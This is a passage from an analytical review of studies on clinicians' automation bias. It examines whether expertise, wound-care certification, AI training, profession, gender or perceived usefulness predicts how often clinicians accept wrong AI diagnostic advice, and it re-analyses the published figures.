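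Clinicians' knowledge of the system could also matter. In the mammography experiment, the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, and 30% of the rest were wrong. The chest X-ray readers received training on the AI and saw examples of its predictions before they started. Beginners who have little else to judge by may be especially likely to trust a system that starts with a perfect record. If so, the gap between beginners and more experienced readers would be smaller in a hospital that shows its staff how the AI performs than it was in the mammography experiment.

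Some wrong advice is also easier to check. When an AI marks a possible aneurysm, the reader knows exactly where to look, and an expert can recognise a harmless variant there. Nobody can verify a tumour cell percentage at a glance, and counting the cells takes too long for routine work. This may be why the most experienced pathologists still gave the AI's estimate nearly half the weight, while very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were no more likely to suspect an aneurysm after a false alarm.

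Differences in case difficulty can hide the effect of skill. Strong readers get more hard cases right than weak readers do, and readers are presumably more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the case is hard. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten easy and ten hard images, all with wrong advice, and everyone abandons 10% of their correct diagnoses on the easy images and 50% on the hard ones. A weak reader who gets nine easy and two hard images right gives up an average of 1.9 of 11 correct diagnoses, or 17%. A strong reader who gets ten easy and eight hard images right gives up an average of five of 18, or 28%.

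The strong reader seems easier to mislead, even though both readers respond the same way to any given image. This could be one reason the more accurate endoscopists seemed no more resistant to wrong advice than the others. To find out whether skill protects readers, researchers need to compare strong and weak readers who got the same image right, and measure their skill on other images.

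## Does specialist certification or training in AI protect?

A wound care course can teach a nurse what macerated skin looks like, so she has a reason to reject a recommendation that doesn't fit the photograph. A course on AI can teach her how often such systems make mistakes and on what kinds of cases. If she takes only the AI course, she may know that one recommendation in three is wrong but not which one. She could then avoid wrong advice only by following the system less often, which would also mean rejecting some correct advice.

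In a 2024 experiment by Kücking and colleagues, clinicians with a wound care certificate accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations. The team called for thorough training, but they recorded training in wound care and not in AI, so their result isn't evidence about whether AI courses help.

### What a wound care certificate involves

The German wound healing society ICW certifies "wound experts" after a 42-hour basic course, and physicians also spend eight hours shadowing colleagues (*Infoblatt Wundseminare und Kontakte 2026*, ICW, 2026). Uniklinik Ulm's *Basiskurs Wundexperte ICW®* (2026) gives the timetable of one such course, which is open to physicians, nurses and some other staff. The first five days cover wound healing, skin care, wound assessment, pain, hygiene, leg ulcers, diabetic feet, pressure ulcers and wound cleaning. None of these topics concerns AI. Wound assessment shares a day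 with pain and hygiene, so recognising maceration can be only a small part of the course.

The ICW (2026) examination rules include a written test, a case paper and an oral colloquium. To keep the certificate, holders must earn at least eight further-training points a year, or 40 in five years (ICW, 2025). German home-care rules require some wound experts to extend their basic training to 84 hours, and DocCheck's *Fortbildung in der Wundbehandlung* describes a module for them. Two clinicians counted as certified in a study may therefore have had quite different amounts of training.

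### Qualified clinicians are more accurate without AI

In their later test of 481 clinicians, Kücking and colleagues examined which kinds of expertise were associated with accurate judgements of maceration. They classed clinicians as qualified if they were certified nurses or physicians who had completed or were undergoing specialist training in dermatology.

Qualified clinicians were 8.3 percentage points more accurate than unqualified ones after adjustment for the other characteristics. Each extra point of diagnostic self-confidence on a 10-point scale was associated with a 1.5 percentage point increase in accuracy. Work experience and a professional focus on wounds had no effect.

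Clinicians who focus on wounds did no better than others, which makes it less likely that the certificate's apparent benefit comes only from seeing more wounds.

The way Kücking and colleagues chose their images may have favoured certified clinicians. A certified wound expert picked 110 photographs of leg ulcers in which the answer seemed clear, and five more ICW-qualified experts judged them independently. From the photographs on which the experts agreed, the researchers took 15 with maceration and 15 without. Answers counted as correct if they matched the experts' verdict, so certified nurses may have scored well partly because they had learned the same conventions as the experts. This is less of a worry because the experts were unanimous, so the photographs presumably included few borderline cases.

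An image classifier got 90% of the same photographs right, compared with an average of 85% for qualified clinicians and about 73% for the others. If they had always followed the classifier, qualified clinicians would have gained 5 percentage points and the others about 17 (own arithmetic). This supports the 2024 paper's claim that non-specialists could gain the most from such a system, at least when the photographs are clear and the system is this accurate.

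None of the 481 clinicians saw AI advice, so the study can't show whether qualified clinicians are harder to mislead. As calculated earlier, their greater skill alone could account for most of the gap between certified and uncertified clinicians in the 2024 experiment. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that experts are less susceptible to incorrect AI advice, but cites only two studies for this.

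### Medical training in the autism study

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, compared 11 clinicians who had completed their medical training with 10 who had not, and analysed right and wrong advice separately. Each clinician read the records of four children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

For two of the four children, the participants had help from software that underlines behaviours relevant to autism. It also suggests a diagnosis by counting how many criteria in the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, the underlined behaviours meet. The suggestion was wrong for two of the eight children in the study. Participants made the right decision 62.5% of the time after a right suggestion and 40.0% after a wrong one. The table gives the number of correct decisions, calculated from the published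 percentages:

| | Without the software | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training not completed | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Training completed | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

After a wrong suggestion, every trainee made the wrong decision, while the clinicians who had finished their training did about as well as they did without the software. The interaction between completed training and the correctness of the suggestion was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The two groups were almost equally accurate without the software, so a general difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result.

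The pattern fits the idea that training protects, but it comes from just ten decisions. The difference between 0 of 4 and 4 of 6 has a p-value of about 0.08 (own arithmetic, Fisher's exact test).

Six of the ten decisions also concern a flawed case, that of a child the researchers called River. They meant to remove any stated diagnosis from the records but missed a sentence saying that River had autism. The software wrongly suggested that River did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the record without the software. The missed sentence could even have caused some errors, because a clinician who read that River already had the diagnosis might have seen no need for a referral.

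Clinicians who read River's record alone were wrong half the time. If trainees would also have got half of such cases wrong without help, four errors in a row would happen by chance one time in 16.

Leroy and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may also be too sceptical, since they did worse after right suggestions (56%) than after wrong ones (67%). The data can't support this. Only six clinicians saw a wrong suggestion, so one different decision would have changed the 67% to 50% or 83%. The right and wrong suggestions also concerned different children.

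"Completed training" here means medical training, which takes years, so clinicians who have completed it also tend to be older and more experienced. None of the participants had formal education in AI. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training, which teaches people what AI can do, where it fails and how to check its output, but their study did not test it.

### Physicians with AI training still did worse with wrong advice

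Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist in Lahore, and his colleagues have run randomised trials with physicians trained in AI. One trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and later appeared in the journal NEJM AI. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

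The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the original, error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the participants' reasoning.

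| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the errors in the other three cases did not affect scores in these, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in each case where they appeared (own arithmetic). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The drop was presumably larger among these participants, since the errors could hardly have affected those who didn't consult it.

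The trial suggests that 20 hours of AI training doesn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice. All the physicians in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more.

The 14-point difference also overstates the harm from the errors, because the comparison group received correct advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a summary of a talk, wrongly describes that group as "unassisted".

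The abstract gives no results by experience or gender, and the trial was too small to compare such groups usefully. If the physicians were split into two equal groups by experience, the difference in effect between the groups would have a margin of error of about ±11 points (own calculation). An effect of 10 points in one group and 18 in the other could easily be due to chance.

In the summary, Qazi also attributes a gain of 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial to AI-literacy training. That trial appears to be *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All 60 physicians in it had received AI training, so the difference between its two groups can't be an effect of the training.

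### Warnings on top of training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested whether warnings would help physicians who already had AI training, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. The 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a traffic-light colour. Three language models from different families rated each recommendation, and the physicians saw the average.

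The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So training had left room for improvement, though the true effect may be too small to matter much. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points (own arithmetic). Some of the gain may instead have come from the other cases, where a green light could have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, but the abstract doesn't report the two groups of cases separately.

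The traffic light can show physicians which particular recommendation may be wrong, which an AI course can't do. Its value depends on whether the other three models detect the error. They may detect a deliberately planted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes by itself, since models trained on similar text could make the same error. A wrong recommendation with a green light might then be more persuasive than one with no rating.

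### A lecture and a practice case

Medical schools have started to teach students about AI errors. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise for 185 second-year students. After a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and didn't change for 94. One student in seven did worse after consulting the AI, despite having just attended a lecture on its limitations. Some of the 26 may have changed their minds for other reasons. The study apparently had no group without the lecture, so we can't tell whether more students would have done worse without it.

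The weakest students improved the most, though some of them had probably just been unlucky in their first ranking.

Hayden and colleagues also asked the students how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. The researchers conclude that students did not seem to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably, but a student who follows bad advice and reports a strong influence has answered accurately. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the AI had made their answers better or worse.

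### How to test the training itself

In the wider literature, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites studies in which carefully designed training before people used an AI reduced their inappropriate reliance on it. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) describes automation bias as "not reliably eliminated by training". Both claims can be right, since training may reduce a bias without eliminating it.

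The content of the training probably matters too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a field experiment in which management consultants learned prompt engineering, or how to word requests to an AI. Such training may help people get more out of a system without making them better at noticing its mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes that people practise debugging an AI by using its explanations to work out where it goes wrong. The aim is to discourage blind acceptance without making people reject useful advice.

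In the systematic review *Implementation of AI in oncology*, most AI projects gave users little or no formal training, and one gave trainee surgeons a one-minute video. A trial could therefore compare a proper course with what often happens now.

No trial that randomly assigned clinicians to AI training or no training, and then measured how often they accepted wrong advice, appears to have been published by October 2026. Such a trial would give one group the course and put the other on a waiting list. Everyone would then diagnose the same set of cases, with each clinician randomly receiving right advice, wrong advice or no advice on each case. With invented results, the accuracy of the groups might look like this:

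| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Trained, if the course makes people more sceptical of all advice | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Trained, if the course helps people recognise errors | 70% | 90% | 60% |

In both trained scenarios, accuracy with wrong advice is 10 points higher than in the untrained group, so both courses would look successful in a trial that used only wrong advice. But if the system is right in nine cases out of ten, the more sceptical clinicians would be 8 points less accurate overall than the untrained ones, because their accuracy is 10 points lower in the nine cases with correct advice and 10 points higher in the one with wrong advice.

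The cases without advice would show whether the course had changed clinicians' diagnostic skill. They also help to separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included such a comparison in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, though they did not test training. Misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The researchers could therefore attribute the gap between the two mainly to harm from the misleading ones.

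Researchers could also randomly offer clinicians a wound care course, the AI course, both or neither. They could then test which course reduces acceptance of wrong advice, and whether the AI course works better for people who can already judge a wound.

A trial like this would have to be considerably larger than the trials with AI-trained physicians. Suppose untrained clinicians accept 40% of wrong recommendations and the course lowers this to 30%. If each clinician sees six wrong recommendations, and answers from the same clinician correlate at 0.2, the trial would need about 120 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (own calculation). The total of about 240 is slightly more than the wound-care study had.

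Clinicians tested just after a course on AI errors will expect to find some in the test, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary working day months later, when the system has been right for weeks. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations run exercises to test whether staff recognise mistakes in AI advice, and use healthcare as their example. Researchers could run such drills unannounced several months after a course to see whether it still helps clinicians catch errors, provided that nobody acts on the planted advice with a real patient.

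## Do profession and gender make a difference?

In the 2024 wound-care study, physicians accepted about 9 percentage points fewer wrong recommendations than comparable nurses, and women accepted about 8 points fewer than comparable men. Neither result has much support from other research groups so far. If these differences are real, they must come from something that tends to go with profession or gender, such as knowledge of the task, confidence, responsibility for the diagnosis or a particular reason for volunteering, rather than from profession or gender itself.

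### Nurses and physicians

Of the studies described so far, only those by Kücking and colleagues had nurses and physicians judge the same images with AI advice. Physicians did clearly better than nurses in the 2024 analysis, but only after adjustment, and profession had no significant effect in the 2026 analysis. The evidence therefore comes from one research group and one kind of judgement, and from at most two samples, because the two analyses may share participants.

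Kücking and colleagues suggested that physicians might do better because they are more self-confident, but responsibility could also be a reason. Physicians who usually make the final diagnosis may be more used to overruling suggestions than nurses who usually report their observations to someone else. But nobody in an online experiment is responsible for a patient, so only the habit could carry over. Wound care is also an unusual field for comparing physicians with nurses, because so many nurses have specialist training in it.

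Researchers could test these ideas by asking participants how confident they are and who makes this decision where they work. If adding their answers to the regression shrank the gap between nurses and physicians, confidence or responsibility would explain part of it. Task knowledge may also explain part of the gap, and studies that compare physicians with people other than nurses provide some evidence on this.

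### Lay people, students and physicians

The most prominent recent comparison, on skin disease, is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran separate experiments with lay people and physicians.

The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a short written explanation. A language model wrote the explanations to justify the AI's answer, right or wrong.

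| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy with right advice | Change in accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The extra harm from explaining a wrong answer was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.108), but the explanations significantly widened the gap between right and wrong advice (p = 0.032).

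The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed in their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed one of four conditions, such as Lyme disease or eczema. Wrong advice changed the accuracy of their first choice by about two percentage points at most. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall". Xu gives Zewe a similar explanation in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

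The physicians' results are weaker evidence of resistance to wrong advice than they seem. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen by 21 points. About half of them gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If the images with wrong advice were as hard as the others, those physicians made only about 20 correct diagnoses in total that the advice could have led them to change (own arithmetic).

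Measuring accuracy also leaves out many cases where a physician follows wrong advice. Suppose the patient has Lyme disease, the physician first thinks of ringworm and the AI suggests eczema. If she switches to eczema, the AI has influenced her, but her accuracy doesn't change because she was already wrong. The lay people chose between only two answers, so every switch changed their accuracy.

Even when the AI was right, the physicians didn't often make its answer their first choice. With AI, their first choice was correct about 33% of the time, although the AI was correct about 80% of the time. They used its suggestions more readily lower on their lists, and one of their three diagnoses was correct about 60% of the time. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore be a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

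### Students and physicians on the same task

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students because the tasks for lay people and physicians aren't directly comparable. They counted participants as "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was correct. After adjustment for other characteristics, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

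Other characteristics in the same regression mattered about as much. Among people of the same professional status, those who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential. Each extra point on a short reasoning test lowered that likelihood by another 4.4 points. The difference between physicians and others may therefore partly reflect knowledge and habits of thought that vary a lot among physicians.

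The measure of deference also has a serious flaw, because it counts errors that people would have made without the AI. Most participants saw only two or three images with wrong advice. Suppose everyone sees two and ignores the AI, and students get 8% of such images right and physicians 12%. About 85% of students and 77% of physicians would get both images wrong, and the study would class them as deferential as long as they got something else right. The gap would be about 7 points, as large as the published one, even though the AI influenced nobody (own arithmetic with invented accuracy rates).

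The regression doesn't show resilience rising steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI also states that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". People with 10 to 20 years' medical experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians in the study averaged six years' experience, so it provides little information about long careers.

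### When medical knowledge is no help

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians correct an AI's mistakes when the evidence contradicts it. After exclusions, the analysis included 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another. Both experiments concerned treatment rather than diagnosis and used an invented disease and drug.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups had the same chance of recovery. In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In Experiment 2, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect.

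At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
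| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels strongly influenced the physicians in both experiments. In Experiment 1, the average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, so about five fewer recovered (own arithmetic). In Experiment 2, the physicians also believed that a useless drug worked.

The wording of the question may explain some of the high ratings. A physician who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recover would answer 70 in both experiments, which is close to the ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive. But that interpretation can't explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups' ratings, since treated patients in both groups recovered equally often.

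Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users, and they conclude that physicians tend to rely on AI recommendations as other people do. But the new experiments included no lay people, and participants in the earlier study weren't explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. The results show that physicians make this mistake, but not whether they make it more or less often than the public.

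The physicians also had no medical reason to doubt the labels, because the disease was invented. They could discover the error only by keeping track of recoveries. Their results are consistent with the idea that physicians resist wrong advice mainly when they know something about the case, rather than because medical training makes them sceptical of machines in general. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians trained in clinical research might do better, since they have more practice testing hypotheses against results.

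Task knowledge also seems to matter among physicians who do the same task. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine review chest X-rays with right or wrong diagnostic advice, which supposedly came from either an AI or another radiologist. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a summary of the work, reports that wrong advice misled both groups, whatever its supposed source. The effect was stronger in the internal and emergency physicians, who had less expertise in the task.

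That difference is within one profession, so a study that only compared nurses with physicians would miss it. It may also partly reflect skill at reading X-rays. The researchers varied the source and correctness of the advice, but every physician received some. Without advice, internal and emergency physicians presumably misread more X-rays than radiologists do, so they would make more errors when given wrong advice even if it influenced both groups equally.

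If physicians also follow wrong advice from a colleague, part of what looks like automation bias is a general tendency to accept advice. A nurse who accepts a wrong AI recommendation might have accepted the same one from a physician, in which case the nurse's view of AI would explain little of the error.

### Women and men in the otitis study

The Swedish otitis study reports results by gender for right and wrong advice separately, so it can help test the suggestion that women are more critical of AI. Hedman and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between women and men without AI, but women did better than men with it. The percentages of diagnoses given up and errors corrected were calculated for this report from the published ratios.

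| | Women (167) | Men (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence without AI, from 1 to 6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy with AI | 77% | 73% |
| "Automation bias" ratio | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct diagnoses given up after wrong advice | 55% | 55% |
| Ratio of errors kept to errors corrected after right advice | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Errors corrected after right advice | 55% | 45% |

Women gave up correct diagnoses after wrong advice as often as men did, but corrected more of their errors after right advice. This doesn't fit the explanation that women were more critical of AI, because they should then have rejected more of its advice, including some that was right. Their greater use of right advice would account for nearly three of the four points by which they were more accurate than men with AI (own calculation).

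Differences in experience don't explain why men corrected fewer errors than women. More of the women were students, who corrected fewer of their errors than experienced physicians did. Based on the results for each experience group, men should have corrected slightly more errors than women (own arithmetic).

Confidence is a more promising explanation, but it fits only half of the result. The women were less confident without AI, and under Lee and Moray's trade-off between trust and self-confidence, less confident people should follow more advice. That would explain why the women followed more correct advice, but they should also have followed more wrong advice, and apparently they didn't.

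However, the equal ratios for wrong advice are imprecise because they are based on three images and 322 correct unaided diagnoses. If women and men made these diagnoses in proportion to their numbers, the difference between their overturn rates has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way (own arithmetic). The otitis study therefore can't rule out a difference of about 8 points, the size of the adjusted gap in the wound-care study, although the two studies used different measures. The result for right advice is based on far more decisions, but it depends on the part of the decision table that doesn't match the reported accuracy.

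### Other evidence on gender

The finding that women accept fewer wrong recommendations comes from only one research group. That group's 2026 analysis can't confirm it, because the analysis combined right and wrong advice and may include many of the same people.

Xu and colleagues included gender in their regressions, although it wasn't a focus of their study. Among physicians and medical students, men were 4.9 points more likely than women to be deferential (interval −0.3 to 10.2, p = 0.067). This is in the same direction as the wound-care result but could be due to chance. Among lay people there was no sign of a difference (−0.1 points, interval −7.5 to 7.4).

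The result for physicians and students also has the problem described earlier, that less accurate people are more likely to count as deferential whatever the AI does. Male physicians were about 7 points less accurate than female physicians across their answers with and without AI, though the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). Among lay people, men were about 4 points less accurate, a significant difference.

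A difference in skill might explain some of the gender gap in the wound-care study in the same way, because accounting for the six-image baseline test removes only about 30% of any such difference. If women were about 11 points more accurate than men without AI, the published gap of 7.9 points could appear even if wrong advice affected both equally (own arithmetic). An advantage that large seems unlikely given the other studies, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

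The wound-care regression also makes women's opinions of AI a less likely explanation for the result, because it adjusts for perceived benefit. The 7.9 points are the estimated difference between women and men who rated the system equally useful. Women might still be more critical in ways that the questions about benefit didn't capture, such as being more inclined to check a particular recommendation.

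Clinicians who are more critical of AI don't consistently rely on it less, either. In the skin study, trust in AI didn't significantly predict deference among physicians and students, though it did among lay people. Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians in Experiment 1 about their general attitudes to AI and how reliable they had found the system. Neither significantly changed how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the physicians answered after the task and the result for positive attitudes was close to significant (p = 0.073).

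Confidence doesn't explain the wound-care result any better. In the skin study, male physicians were about 9.5 points more confident than female physicians on what appears to be a 100-point scale (interval 2.0 to 17.1). Men were also more confident in the otitis study. If lower confidence makes people accept more advice, women should have accepted more wrong recommendations in the wound-care study, but they accepted fewer.

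Published results may also overstate the differences between women and men, because researchers who find an unexpected difference have more reason to mention it than those who find none. Researchers usually record gender to describe their participants, but they don't always analyse it. Vinas and colleagues, for example, recorded it in both experiments but didn't report results by gender. Kücking and colleagues hadn't expected their gender result, so it needs a new test with a hypothesis stated in advance.

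### Why neither label should decide who gets safeguards

Even if the wound-care differences were real and general, knowing a clinician's gender or profession would do little to predict how often that clinician accepts wrong advice. The raw gap between men and women was about 10 points, but individual scores varied by about 24 points around the average. If we picked one man and one woman from the study at random, the man would have accepted more wrong recommendations about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. If we picked a nurse and a physician, the nurse would have accepted more about 52% of the time. We calculated the 62% and 52% figures ourselves, assuming smoothly distributed scores and splitting ties equally.

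Safeguards based on profession or gender would also miss many errors. If a hospital with the same mix of staff as the study required a second opinion only when a man agreed with the AI, it would miss just over half of the accepted errors, because women accepted wrong advice less often but outnumbered men. Applying the rule only to nurses would miss the physicians' errors, more than a third of the total (own arithmetic).

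The rule would also burden the wrong people. A male nurse with a wound care certificate and an excellent record would need a second opinion, while a less careful female colleague wouldn't. The research on X-rays suggests this would happen in other specialties too, since decision-making differed widely even among physicians with the same level of expertise.

A hospital could instead require a second opinion for certain decisions, whoever makes them, such as changing a diagnosis to match the AI's. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar when the AI significantly changes a clinician's first assessment, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

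The evidence that clinicians defer more when they see the AI's answer first is suggestive. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. With about 19 physicians in each condition, that is a difference of only three or four people (own arithmetic). But a hospital could have all its staff make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. It would then also have a record of each clinician's unaided diagnoses, which is better information about that clinician than profession or gender.

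## Do clinicians who find a system useful accept more of its errors?

In the wound-care study, clinicians who saw more benefit in the AI accepted more of its wrong recommendations, by 2.5 percentage points for each point on the rating scale. Kücking and colleagues asked for the ratings after the clinicians had used the system, so accepting the errors may have caused the belief in its benefit, rather than the other way round. If the belief does cause the errors, a hospital could use a cheap questionnaire to find the clinicians most at risk. However, two small studies that asked about trust beforehand found little sign that it predicts who accepts wrong advice.

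### What the benefit score measures

The three ratings behind the score come from the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people take up new software at work. In the original 1980s version, people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Venkatesh and Davis, 2000) added reasons why people find a system useful. Some are social, such as whether colleagues expect you to use it. The others are whether the system is relevant to your job, does its task well, gives results you can point to and is easy to use. In surveys of 156 people at four organisations, the model explained 40% to 60% of the variation in perceived usefulness.

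Kücking and colleagues call their three items effectiveness, efficiency and usefulness but don't give the wording. Judging by these names, participants probably rated whether the system helped them do the task well, saved effort and was worth having.

Trust is the belief that a system will help you when you are unsure of the answer and a mistake would matter. It differs from perceived usefulness, and a clinician can have either without the other. A nurse may find a wound-assessment system useful because it speeds up her documentation but still check every answer it gives, while a colleague who rarely sees wounds may trust it completely but have no use for it. General attitudes to AI differ from both because people hold them before they encounter a particular system.

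Using perceived benefit as a stand-in for trust has some support. Kücking and colleagues cite a qualitative study of German health professionals in which perceived benefit seemed to increase trust in AI. In the technology acceptance model, people also find a system more useful if they think its output is good, which is close to trusting it. But a qualitative study can't establish how closely perceived benefit and trust are related, and some reasons for finding a system useful, such as colleagues' expectations, have little to do with trust. The close agreement among the three ratings suggests that they measure a single opinion, but that opinion may not be trust.

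### Ratings given after the task

A bigger problem is that clinicians rated the system after seeing its recommendations. Suppose two clinicians both accept the three correct recommendations. The first also accepts two of the three wrong ones, so she thinks the system was right five times out of six. The second spots all three errors, so she thinks it was right half the time and has good reason to rate it lower, even if both started with the same opinion. The paper mentions no feedback that could have corrected the first clinician's impression.

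This reverse effect would not have to be large to produce the published association. If each wrong recommendation a clinician accepted raised her benefit rating by about half a point on the seven-point scale, that alone would be enough (own arithmetic, assuming the score is an average of the three ratings).

Differences in skill could also explain the association, because clinicians who find maceration hard to recognise have more reason to welcome help. The six-image baseline test only partly controls for these differences.

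Researchers could rule out the possibility that clinicians' answers influence their ratings by asking for the ratings after a short demonstration but before the task. Venkatesh and Davis, for example, first surveyed people before their organisations had introduced the new software. Skill could still influence both the ratings and the answers.

Researchers could also account for differences in skill by raising or lowering clinicians' expectations at random. Half of the clinicians would read about wounds that the system had judged correctly when specialists hadn't, and the other half about wounds that it had misjudged. Both descriptions could be true of the same system, so researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone. Everyone would then see the same mix of right and wrong recommendations. If the first group accepted more of the wrong ones, the difference in expectations would be the cause.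 Researchers could also test whether higher expectations led clinicians to accept more of the right ones.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues' trial of warnings came close to this design. But the physicians who saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy also saw the traffic-light ratings, so the trial can't separate the effect of their general expectations from that of the specific warnings.

### Trust before and after the task

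Goddard measured trust before and after a prescribing experiment, apparently the one that she and two colleagues published in a journal in 2014. Twenty-six general practitioners (GPs) each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, whose diagnoses they could take as given. After each prescription, they saw a suggestion from a simulated decision-support system and could change the prescription. The suggestion was right for 14 patients and wrong for six. The GPs rated their trust in such systems in general before they started, and their trust in this one at the end.

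The GPs changed 117 of their 520 prescriptions, 27 of them from right to wrong. GPs with more general trust at the start did not change significantly more prescriptions than the others, or make significantly more right-to-wrong changes. But those who said at the end that they trusted the simulated system had changed significantly more prescriptions. They had also made more right-to-wrong changes, with a p-value of 0.07 on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14 (own arithmetic).

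We would expect this pattern if following a system's advice makes people trust it. But we would also expect it if the GPs formed an opinion of the system in the first few cases and then acted on that opinion, since general trust in decision support doesn't necessarily carry over to a particular program. The comparison of general trust is also rough, because Goddard had only 26 participants and counted six GPs with no experience of such systems as having low trust.

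Distrusting the system did not always keep the GPs from accepting its errors either. Four of them described it as unreliable, yet all four had changed prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two had changed a right prescription to a wrong one at least once.

The GPs' confidence in each prescription better indicated whether they would change it. Among the 24 who changed any, initial confidence averaged 3.8 out of 6 for the prescriptions they changed and 4.5 for those they kept. Goddard also tested Lee and Moray's trade-off between trust and self-confidence. GPs with high trust and low confidence changed the most prescriptions, and those with low trust and high confidence changed the fewest.

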